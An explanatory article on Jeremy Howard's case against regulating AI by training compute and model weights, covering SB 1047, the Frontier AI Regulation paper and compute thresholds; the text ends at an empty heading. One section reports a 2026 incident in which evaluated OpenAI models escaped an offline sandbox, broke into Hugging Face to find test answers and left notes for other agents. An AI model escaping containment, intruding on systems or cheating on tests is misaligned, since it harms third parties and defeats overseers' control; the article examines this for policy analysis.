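# Jeremy Howard's case against regulating AI by training compute and model weights

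## Howard, the proposals he answered and the technical background

Jeremy Howard is an AI researcher, entrepreneur and teacher. Since 2023 he has argued that AI law should regulate the systems people run, not the building and sharing of the models inside them. A model here means the product of training, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that calculates with them. Lawmakers in several places have instead written or proposed duties for developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Howard thinks such duties would stop developers from publishing the weights of the strongest models and leave a few large companies in control of the technology. Many AI governance researchers reply that regulating a dangerous model only once somebody uses it will often be too late.

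Howard came to policy from teaching and building tools. He co-founded fast.ai, a research institute that tries to make deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) accessible to more people. Lex Fridman, introducing him in the *Jeremy Howard* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, called him a former president of the data-science competition site Kaggle. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a comment sent to the legislators who wrote a Californian bill, Howard (2024) lists among his work the fastai software library, a textbook for readers without a doctorate, and free courses with more than 5 million views.

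He also runs Answer.AI, a research and development lab. In March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that its first project let people adapt a model with 70 billion weights on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards. The team stored the weights at reduced precision, cutting the memory needed for them to about 35 gigabytes, and split the model across two 24-gigabyte cards. The method works only if a larger company has already published the weights.

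### The ULMFiT paper

When Howard writes for lawmakers, he cites a research paper as his main technical credential. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) presented ULMFiT, a method for teaching a network to sort texts when few labelled examples exist. Howard and Ruder first trained the network to predict words in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. They then continued this training on texts from the task at hand, such as film reviews. Finally, they added a small classifier and trained the whole network to sort the texts, in this case into favourable and unfavourable reviews. The Wikipedia stage takes the most computation, but a developer needs to do it only once.

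The hard part was keeping what the network had learned from Wikipedia while it learned something new. Howard and Ruder adjusted the early layers in smaller steps than the late ones, and when training the classifier they began adjusting the layers one at a time, starting with the last. On the IMDb film reviews, their method had an error rate of 4.6%, against 5.9% for the best earlier method they compared. With 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews.

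Howard told the Californian legislators that the ULMFiT paper created the three-stage approach behind all of today's language models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. That claim is too broad. Developers do still follow the general pattern of one compute-heavy round of training on broad text, then adaptation that takes far less compute. But Howard and Ruder credit Dai and Le with first proposing to fine-tune a language model, in 2015, and present their own advance as finding out how to do it well with little data. They also used an older type of network than the transformer, which current models use, and their last stage produced a classifier rather than a chatbot. An outside article from early 2019, The Gradient's *OpenAI*, lists ULMFiT as one of several examples of the trend, alongside OpenAI's GPT, the Allen Institute's ELMo and Google's BERT. Howard was one of the people who made fine-tuning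 practical, so what he writes about it carries weight.

### How developers make a language model

Much of Howard's legal argument depends on what a model physically is. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70b, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The code that runs the model is fewer than 300 lines long and mostly multiplies lists of numbers and adds up the results. Some lists hold the weights, and others represent the words the user typed.

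Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, and the program predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on other examples, starting from the base model's weights.

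Fine-tuning can take very little computing time. Howard's example is Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72b whose makers spent about 0.03% of the original training time on it. Qwen 2 gave the Chinese government's position when asked about Taiwan or the detention of Uyghurs, while Dolphin described Taiwan's status as disputed and reported the detentions. Howard concludes that anyone can entirely change any model's behaviour in a few hours on one modest computer. Dolphin supports this claim as it applies to what a model will answer, but is weaker evidence that fine-tuning can add abilities the base model never had.

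Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums or multiplications. For each token, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its guess, and working out how to correct the weight costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

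Answer.AI and its partners published ModernBERT, a small language model, in December 2024. Its larger version has 395 million weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (3.95 × 10^8) × (2 × 10^12), or 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI legislation, is about 21,000 times larger. Some models use only part of their weights on each token, and the formula includes only that part. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion weights but uses 17 billion of them at a time.

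By the same formula, fine-tuning takes little computation because it usually involves far fewer tokens. In June 2024 Howard said that training the base model generally took more than 99% of all training computation. His figure predates reasoning models, for which developers have used much more computation after base training.

### The white paper of July 2023

The proposals that drew Howard into this debate came from a 2023 paper by 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorses every claim, according to a note in the paper. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) addressed highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The researchers wrote "could" because developers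 and regulators have to act before they know what a model can do. They wanted a rough way to identify the likely cases in advance, and suggested starting with models trained with very large amounts of computation. In a footnote they mentioned 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had used by then. They also conceded that their definition was not yet precise enough for a statute.

They gave three reasons for stepping in before a model reaches the public. One is that dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. A model's average performance improves smoothly with scale, but particular skills sometimes appear suddenly, and nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do. Users keep finding new abilities after launch. For instance, simply asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.

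A model is also hard to keep safe once people are using it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Whether an output does harm may also depend on facts the developer cannot see, since the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The remaining reason is proliferation. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost far less. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than could build one. Others can get a model if its developer publishes it, a rival reproduces it (commonly within one or two years) or somebody steals it. Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and users posted them on public websites within a week.

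Anderljung and colleagues used these reasons to argue against relying on rules for particular uses of AI. Such rules bind hospitals, banks and police forces, which a regulator can find, but do much less to restrain criminals and hostile governments, to whom a dangerous general-purpose model would also be useful.

They proposed that experts, companies and civil society write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure requirements, audits and whistleblower protections. A supervisory authority could fine companies that broke the standards or bar them from the market. The standards would require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, have outside experts scrutinize them, and base release decisions on the assessed risk. At the highest level of risk, the developer would keep the model off the market, guard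 it against theft and consider deleting it.

"Frontier AI Regulation" makes licensing its strongest proposal and also its most heavily qualified. A company might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug maker needs approval to sell a medicine, and perhaps another to develop it. The paper calls development licences worth considering because, before launch, thieves can take a model and companies already use new models internally. But it reserves licensing for the riskiest activities and says that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents, which is close to Howard's main objection.

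Howard read drafts of the white paper before it came out. In an appendix to *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) explains that his essay began as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses. Two of the paper's lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, agreed to the review and gave him the drafts, and a third author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him sharpen the criticism. The paper thanks Howard for his feedback.

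### Howard's statements from 2019 to 2026

Four years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that another group could train an equivalent in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. Withholding the model would give the public a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But it would also leave the tool to whoever could pay, such as a foreign state running disinformation campaigns, while the people targeted had nothing to defend themselves with.

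By the time he wrote his essay on the white paper, Howard had made up his mind. He argued that a model only turns some numbers into other numbers and can do no harm until somebody connects it to something, so the law should regulate "usage" and not "development". He added that licences would concentrate power in the companies that held them. The essay's web address contains the date 2023-11-07, but Howard dated the text 10 July 2023, so the essay cannot be a reply to President Biden's Executive Order on AI of October 2023, which introduced a reporting duty tied to training compute.

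On 29 April 2024 Howard applied the same view to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of very large models. In a comment he sent to its authors in a personal capacity, he compared a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He asked legislators to regulate AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

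In an article on 17 June 2024, Howard replaced the terms "usage" and "development", which he considered unclear, with "deployment" and "release". Release means giving the weights and code to someone else, whether free or for money, and deployment means running a system that uses them. Two days later, in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) acknowledged that rules on systems would not stop a bad actor from doing harm with a released model; they would only keep well-meaning people from doing harm by accident. He wrote that society had to choose between more control in fewer hands and wider access for good and bad people alike.

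In June 2026 Howard discussed AI companies that use their own models to build better ones. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, he offered a proposal to people who want a slowdown: the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He reasoned that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That does not quite follow, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the rule would apply to the rival only after the frontier had advanced. Howard said he would rather open up this kind of self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible".

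### Training, release and deployment

A rule about AI models can apply when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases its weights, or when somebody deploys a system built on it. Anderljung and colleagues count publishing a model's weights as a form of broad deployment, so their deployment licence could cover it. Howard calls publishing weights release and treats it as separate from deployment. Both sides can therefore say they favour regulating deployment and still disagree about publication, the act that divides them most.

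Howard accepts binding safety rules on deployment but rejects them on training and release. He defines deployment broadly to include a company's internal use of its own model, which he sees no safety reason to treat differently from a public product. This answers part of the white paper's argument for licensing development, since the rules he accepts would also cover a model that a company uses before launch. They would not require the company to protect the weights from theft, but in 2023 he thought it was impossible to control the copying of models anyway.

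Howard does allow one duty for developers themselves. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that regulation could require them to label their models and datasets with information about how they built or trained them, and he compared this to nutrition labels on food.

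## Regulating deployed systems instead of models

Howard argues that neither creating a model's weights nor running the model is dangerous in itself, because a model only turns numbers into other numbers. He accepts that people can use a model to do harm, but he attributes the harm to a system, which supplies the model's inputs and lets its outputs affect the world. In his example, GPT-4o was a model, while ChatGPT was a system that combined GPT-4o with a website or app and other models, such as one for moderating content.

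Since developers can also cheaply adapt a model to other work, Howard concludes that a model, like pen and paper, the computer or encryption, is neither safe nor unsafe. A pen can be used to write a blackmail note or to help design a cancer drug, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee which. If the law requires developers to show that a model is safe before they publish it, they cannot comply and so cannot publish. A company that keeps its weights private can comply more easily, because it can build safeguards into the system it runs.

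Howard supports the comparison by citing past attempts to control general-purpose tools. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission before publishing books. In the early 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device built to let officials read private messages. Lawmakers later settled on narrower rules, such as those against libel and computer hacking. These cases show that governments can overreach, but Howard chose technologies that turned out well. Governments also control access to some dual-use materials, including dangerous pathogens, and few people object. A pen adds almost nothing to what a would-be poisoner knows, but researchers have to measure how much a given model adds.

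### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Howard criticised California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. By June the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, and it made their developers responsible for some versions that other people produced. The spring text set no limit on this responsibility. Zvi Mowshowitz defended the bill in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* in May 2024, but pointed out that somebody could add unlimited training to a weak model and leave its first developer responsible for the result. He proposed that responsibility pass to the new developer once the extra training reached 25% of the original computation, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. The text of 5 June included a 25% rule.

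Howard answered with the example of Dolphin, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 72b that no longer gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Dolphin's makers used about 0.03% of the original training time, far below the 25% cut-off, so the first developer would have remained responsible for a model that now gave opposite answers. If a model had taken exactly 10^26 operations to train, a fine-tune in the same proportion would take about 3 × 10^22, while the cut-off would be 2.5 × 10^25.

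SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes, not political opinions, so it would not have made anyone liable for Dolphin's answers themselves. Howard also notes that Dolphin's makers started from Qwen 2's base model, so they did not have to undo Alibaba's chat training. That hardly weakens his point about responsibility, since Alibaba had published the base model too.

Legislative staff also doubted that a first developer could guarantee the safety of everything below the cut-off. Their analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), compared leaked and possibly unreliable figures for GPT-4 with OpenAI's guidance on fine-tuning. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one token for every 65 million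 in the original training.

Their amendment did little about it. It replaced 25% with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, about a thousand times the compute needed for a Dolphin-sized fine-tune of a 10^26-operation model, and let a state regulator change the figure from 2027. The final bill added a $10 million cost test. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz took this to mean that the original developer was responsible for any cheaper fine-tune. But the provision was poorly drafted and, read literally, counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out cases like Dolphin.

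### The definition of a model and the "covered system"

Howard also thought that the bill, read literally, would cover almost no large models. It defined an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Developers train a base model only to predict missing words, so in his view it fell outside the definition. Products built on a base model might not be covered either, because their makers do little training of their own and would stay under the compute threshold.

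On 19 June 2024 Howard reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the wording came from AB 2885, a separate bill meant to give California law a single definition of artificial intelligence. Every earlier definition that the bill drew on described a system.

Howard was right about the mismatch, but the loophole was doubtful. The definition covered outputs that *can* influence an environment, and a base model's text can do so once somebody connects the model to one. Other clauses, on theft of weights and on precautions before training, made sense only if the bill covered bare models. The committee's amendments then removed most of the textual basis for Howard's reading by attaching the definition to "artificial intelligence" in general and leaving "artificial intelligence model" without its own definition.

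Howard proposed fixing this by replacing "covered model" with "covered system". A system would be covered if the total computation used to train its models, counting all merges, fine-tunes and combinations, exceeded the threshold. Suppose a company combines a chat model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train with a second model that took 3 × 10^25. Neither reaches the 10^26 threshold, but the system's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company would have to show that the system was safe. A fine-tuned model's total would include the computation used to train its base model, which would close the gap Howard had found.

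The proposal keeps a compute threshold, although Howard writes in the same article that a model's potential for harm is not necessarily tied to its size. The duty would fall on whoever deploys a system, at the point of deployment, rather than on the model's developer. Meta could publish the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train without taking on any duty, but every hospital, university or start-up that built an application on it would be running a covered system. SB 1047 put no such duty on them unless they did an enormous amount of fine-tuning. Howard's proposal has no exemption for small deployers, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill would burden small businesses.

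Howard suggests testing how covered systems behave in practice, with human oversight, a way to appeal decisions, and automatic checks on inputs and outputs. His April 2024 comment to legislators asked for rules for high-risk fields, accountability for harmful use, shared industry standards, and more AI expertise in government. The labels he proposed in 2023 would add some disclosure by developers. Much of the conduct he worries about, such as theft, illegal racial profiling, and making illicit drugs, is already a crime.

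These measures suit a hospital or a power company, which an inspector can visit. Someone who secretly downloads a model to plan an attack will not request an inspection, and can be held liable only after the harm, if at all.

### Guarantees, reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Howard's claim that a safety rule would amount to a ban on open release depends on how much proof the law requires. The June text of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

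The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lowered the standard to "reasonable care". A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which answers part of the pen-and-paper objection.

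On 19 June, Howard made the slightly more careful claim that nobody could "reasonably guarantee" the safety of a model outside a system, but he called this a mathematical necessity, which is too strong. A developer can have experts fine-tune a copy, connect it to tools and test whether it comes close to helping build a weapon. A small, weak model will not, whatever system somebody later puts it in. Mowshowitz thought in May 2024 that he could already give reasonable assurance for every publicly available model, including GPT-4. Testing cannot guarantee safety against better methods of adaptation developed later, but a standard of reasonable care does not require that.

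Part of the objection holds. The June text counted dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The final bill required developers to assess derivatives as well as the original, and barred them from making a model available if an unreasonable risk remained. A company that served its model over the internet could reduce the risk by filtering requests and closing accounts, but one that published the weights could rely only on safeguards that survived fine-tuning. The bill would therefore have blocked open release of a model that could materially help someone cause a catastrophe, while a closed product using the same model might have been allowed. That is a real disadvantage for open developers, but much narrower than the ban on all open frontier models that Howard predicted.

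In an open letter that Howard quotes, Senator Wiener argued that open-source developers could comply by testing their most powerful models for a few extremely hazardous capabilities and adding reasonable safeguards if they found one. Howard replied that a developer can put safeguards in a system but not in a model. That is a good answer for a model with a dangerous capability, but it does not apply to a model whose tests find none.

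Legislators did address another of his complaints. In April he had objected to mandatory shutdowns, which open-source developers feared would extend to copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to training and to copies the developer controlled. On 15 August, Wiener also dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9.

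Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, partly for a reason close to Howard's. Newsom (2024) complained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also objected that it applied strict standards to basic functions if a large system performed them, and missed smaller specialized models that might prove just as dangerous. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He did not mention open-source models or propose to leave release unregulated, so the veto supports Howard's emphasis on context more than it supports his rule.

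Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Mowshowitz objected that the bill would mostly have required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

### The concession of 19 June 2024

Howard's account of what a deployment rule would achieve changed within two days. On 17 June he wrote that regulating only deployment would not make people less safe, and that it would be unsatisfactory if it did. On 19 June he conceded that it would not stop a deliberate bad actor. He added that if developers could give a reasonable guarantee before release, a rule requiring one would prevent harm by both well-meaning and malicious users, and regulating AI would be much easier.

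That is a large concession, because deliberate misuse was one of the main reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for acting before a model spreads. A deployment rule leaves misuse to criminal law and whatever defences the public has. Howard's remaining argument against controlling release is that it would give too much power to too few people. He called this a question of values and was right that a definition could not settle it.

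### A test case from July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a fairer test of Howard's rule because it involved no deliberate misuse. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models acted as agents on virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and they could install software only through an internal service called Artifactory. The agents found flaws in that service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to OpenAI's test.

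Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It later explained that it had never intended to release the main one.

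Howard's rule would have covered that model because he counts internal use as deployment, whereas a rule limited to published weights or public products would not have. In 2024 he had described a similar case, in which a developer might connect a model to outside systems while evaluating it during training. He said this would be a deployment that could do harm.

OpenAI had also left out the kind of safeguards he recommends. It explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied its production protections, or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, to these evaluations. In a similar test it ran later, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the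 break-in. It produced both results in hindsight, but they fit Howard's view that the system around a model largely determines how dangerous the model is.

The timing of the events is harder to reconcile with Howard's proposal. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. To prevent this, Howard's rule would have had to apply during training, before OpenAI gave the models tools. He wrote in 2024 that training needs no separate rules if the law covers internal deployment. That works for a base model that only predicts text. In reinforcement learning, however, developers have a model attempt tasks and reward it for succeeding. When those tasks involve running code on real computers, the training is already a deployment by his definition. A strict deployment rule would therefore regulate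 much of what he calls development.

Howard wants people to test systems to see how they behave, but this was a test, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Under his rule, regulators would also have to decide how securely a company must contain such a test before starting it, and his general list of safeguards does not settle that.

SB 1047 would have handled the case differently if the model had exceeded its compute and cost thresholds. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the July 2024 version did not make clear whether it covered a company's in-house use. The final version covered such use but exempted training and "reasonable evaluation" from both the risk assessment and the ban on unreasonably risky use. Howard's definition has no such exemption, so his rule is stricter on this point.

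The bill was stricter about the early stages of development. Before training began, the developer needed security protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan. It also had to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. An OpenAI team noticed the message-board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an Artifactory outage in July did not know how significant it was. The events in May might not have met the bill's high threshold for reporting, but the deadline would have given the company a reason to decide quickly whether they did. In April 2024 Howard had listed "extensive reporting" among the burdens he wanted legislators to avoid.

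## Training-compute thresholds: Howard's objections and the defence

SB 1047 and Howard's "covered system" proposal would both have applied above 10^26 training operations, a threshold taken from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as genomes. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-team tests. According to Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, the reporting duty also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

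The order did not require a licence to train or release a model. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani thought it was good news on balance for people who favour open models, all of which were then well below the threshold. GPT-4 had reportedly taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the reporting threshold. Biden had asked the Commerce Department to eventually replace the figures with a better test. The department proposed a rule on regular reporting in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

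There is no known reliable record of what Howard said about the order in October or November 2023. The closest is Anaconda's *Making Large Language Models Uncool Again*, an undated summary of a conversation held soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive that November. The interviewers raised the order and the EU's AI Act together, but all the remarks on regulation they attribute to Howard are about the Act, and they warn that they are paraphrasing. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024) recounts that on 3 November a group of academics, investors and start-up heads wrote to the administration that the order could stifle open-source AI. It is unclear whether Howard signed the letter.

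Other people who preferred to regulate applications did object at the time. Mowshowitz collected many of their comments in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, called the threshold a mistake because small companies would eventually cross it: "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, compared such limits to caps on the size of databases (quoted in Willison, 2023).

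### Training on many ordinary machines

In his July 2023 essay, Howard called limits on training compute "impossible to enforce" because people around the world could link their computers and train a model over the internet. He wrote that AI and computer games use the same chips, and that gamers had more computing capacity than AI developers. He cited two precedents: Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to study proteins, and SETI@home, which used them to search for alien radio signals. He admitted that a project on this scale would be hard to organise. In June 2024 he still expected many such projects, especially if governments tightened their control.

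The arithmetic partly supports him. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, can perform about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a second of the kind used in training. At 30% of that speed, one card would perform about 1.5 × 10^21 operations in a year, so about 66,000 cards could reach 10^26 in that time, which is fewer cards than Folding@home has had volunteers.

Communication is the harder problem, because computers that train a model together have to keep their copies of its weights synchronised. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. That is six times the memory of an RTX 4090, and a home connection uploading 100 megabits a second would need more than three hours to send it once. Chips in a data centre exchange corrections to the weights after every training step, but newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo of 2023, let each site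 train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Later projects also compress what they send.

These methods have produced real models. The start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, with 10 billion weights and 1 trillion training tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 operations. Its contributors supplied servers with eight data-centre chips each, not gaming computers. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers described theirs as the largest run of this kind so far. It had 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger still.

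Decentralised training therefore works, but it has not yet given anyone a way around a threshold of 10^26 operations. Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times more computation to reach it. The gap may become easier to close as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because separate computers can generate a model's many attempts at a task with little communication. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model.

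### Would enforcement mean monitoring personal computers?

Howard argued that an effective limit would require surveillance of every computer. He quoted a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, who had helped him sharpen his review of the white paper. Shavit wrote that enforcing rules exhaustively through hardware would mean policing how citizens use their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

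Shavit was explaining why he had designed something narrower. In his scheme, specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. Developers would keep records of their training runs so that an inspector could check them against the snapshots, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. He left out consumer devices. Howard replies that this leaves a gap, because personal computers can train large models too. The gap exists, but on the evidence so far, nobody has used consumer devices to train a frontier model.

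A reporting duty like Biden's needs much less enforcement than a ban. The companies it covered were few and well known, and their data centres are hard to hide. If some developers evaded the duty, the reports from everyone else would still be useful. Narayanan and his co-authors made a stronger version of Howard's point about licences, arguing that as it gets cheaper to train a model of a given ability, preventing people from doing so takes ever more drastic surveillance.

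Mowshowitz used the surveillance argument against regulating only applications. If anyone can run a dangerous model, he wrote in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, regulators would have to check every command people give the model, whereas under a rule on training compute they could concentrate on a few large data centres. This argument works against someone who claims that application rules can prevent deliberate misuse, but Howard has conceded that they cannot.

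### Robodebt and other harm from small models

Howard also objects that a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. His example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that he said had wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services. More precisely, it demanded that people repay benefits they had been entitled to. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the calculation would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, as if they had hidden earnings while on benefits. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

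Nobody trained a model to do this, so no compute threshold could have applied to it. Howard's "covered system" would not have covered it either. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, made a similar point about Biden's order. He argued that someone could mount a gun and an image classifier with fewer than 100 million weights on a robot dog to make a weapon that selects people by ethnicity.

Both examples show that governments need rules for particular uses of software, whatever they do about large models, but not that a threshold is a bad way to find models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act has both rules for particular uses and a compute threshold. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, although a formula as simple as Robodebt's might not count as AI under the Act.

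### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy for risk but defended thresholds as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify a regulator and have the model tested. The results would help determine what safeguards it needed.

Defenders of compute thresholds base their case on a combination of practical advantages. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can calculate the compute before training begins, from the planned number of weights and tokens, while tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would need about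 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support rules like Biden's. Among her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. The two models differ less in training compute than in number of weights, because Meta trained the smaller one on far more text. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, a fifth as many. Hooker recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and an index that takes other signs of risk into account.

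Other evidence supports Hooker on the pace of change. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, developers could match a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations after a little over two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. It reported results comparable to those of leading closed models such as GPT-4o. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) notes that SB 1047's $100 million cost test had the same weakness, since a model that becomes cheaper to train can drop out of the law's scope without becoming safer.

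A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training budgets grow, as Ng predicted. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number of models. But raising the threshold to keep up has a drawback if the purpose is to find dangerous models. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2023 that as algorithms improve, 10^26 operations produce more capable models, which could be a reason to lower the threshold.

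Reasoning models create another difficulty, because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each use. Two systems with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine rules based on training compute. Lawmakers can count reinforcement learning as training, but they cannot know beforehand how much computation a user will use on a hard problem. Howard's focus on deployed systems has an advantage here, because a test of the system can include the computation it is allowed to use.

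Another response is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), using a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research. A company would then face the same duties whether it spent its money on one large training run or many smaller experiments. This would spare most of the small developers Howard worries about, but the duties would still fall on developers and could reach a company like Meta when it publishes weights.

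How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. Wrongly flagging an ordinary model does little harm if its developer only has to file a report, but much more if the developer can't publish the model. Heim and Koessler's defence is a good argument for requiring reporting and testing, but would not by itself justify a ban on release. Missing an efficient, dangerous model is a problem under either kind of rule, which is why Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep updating the threshold and to add other measures.

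### What triggers the rules now

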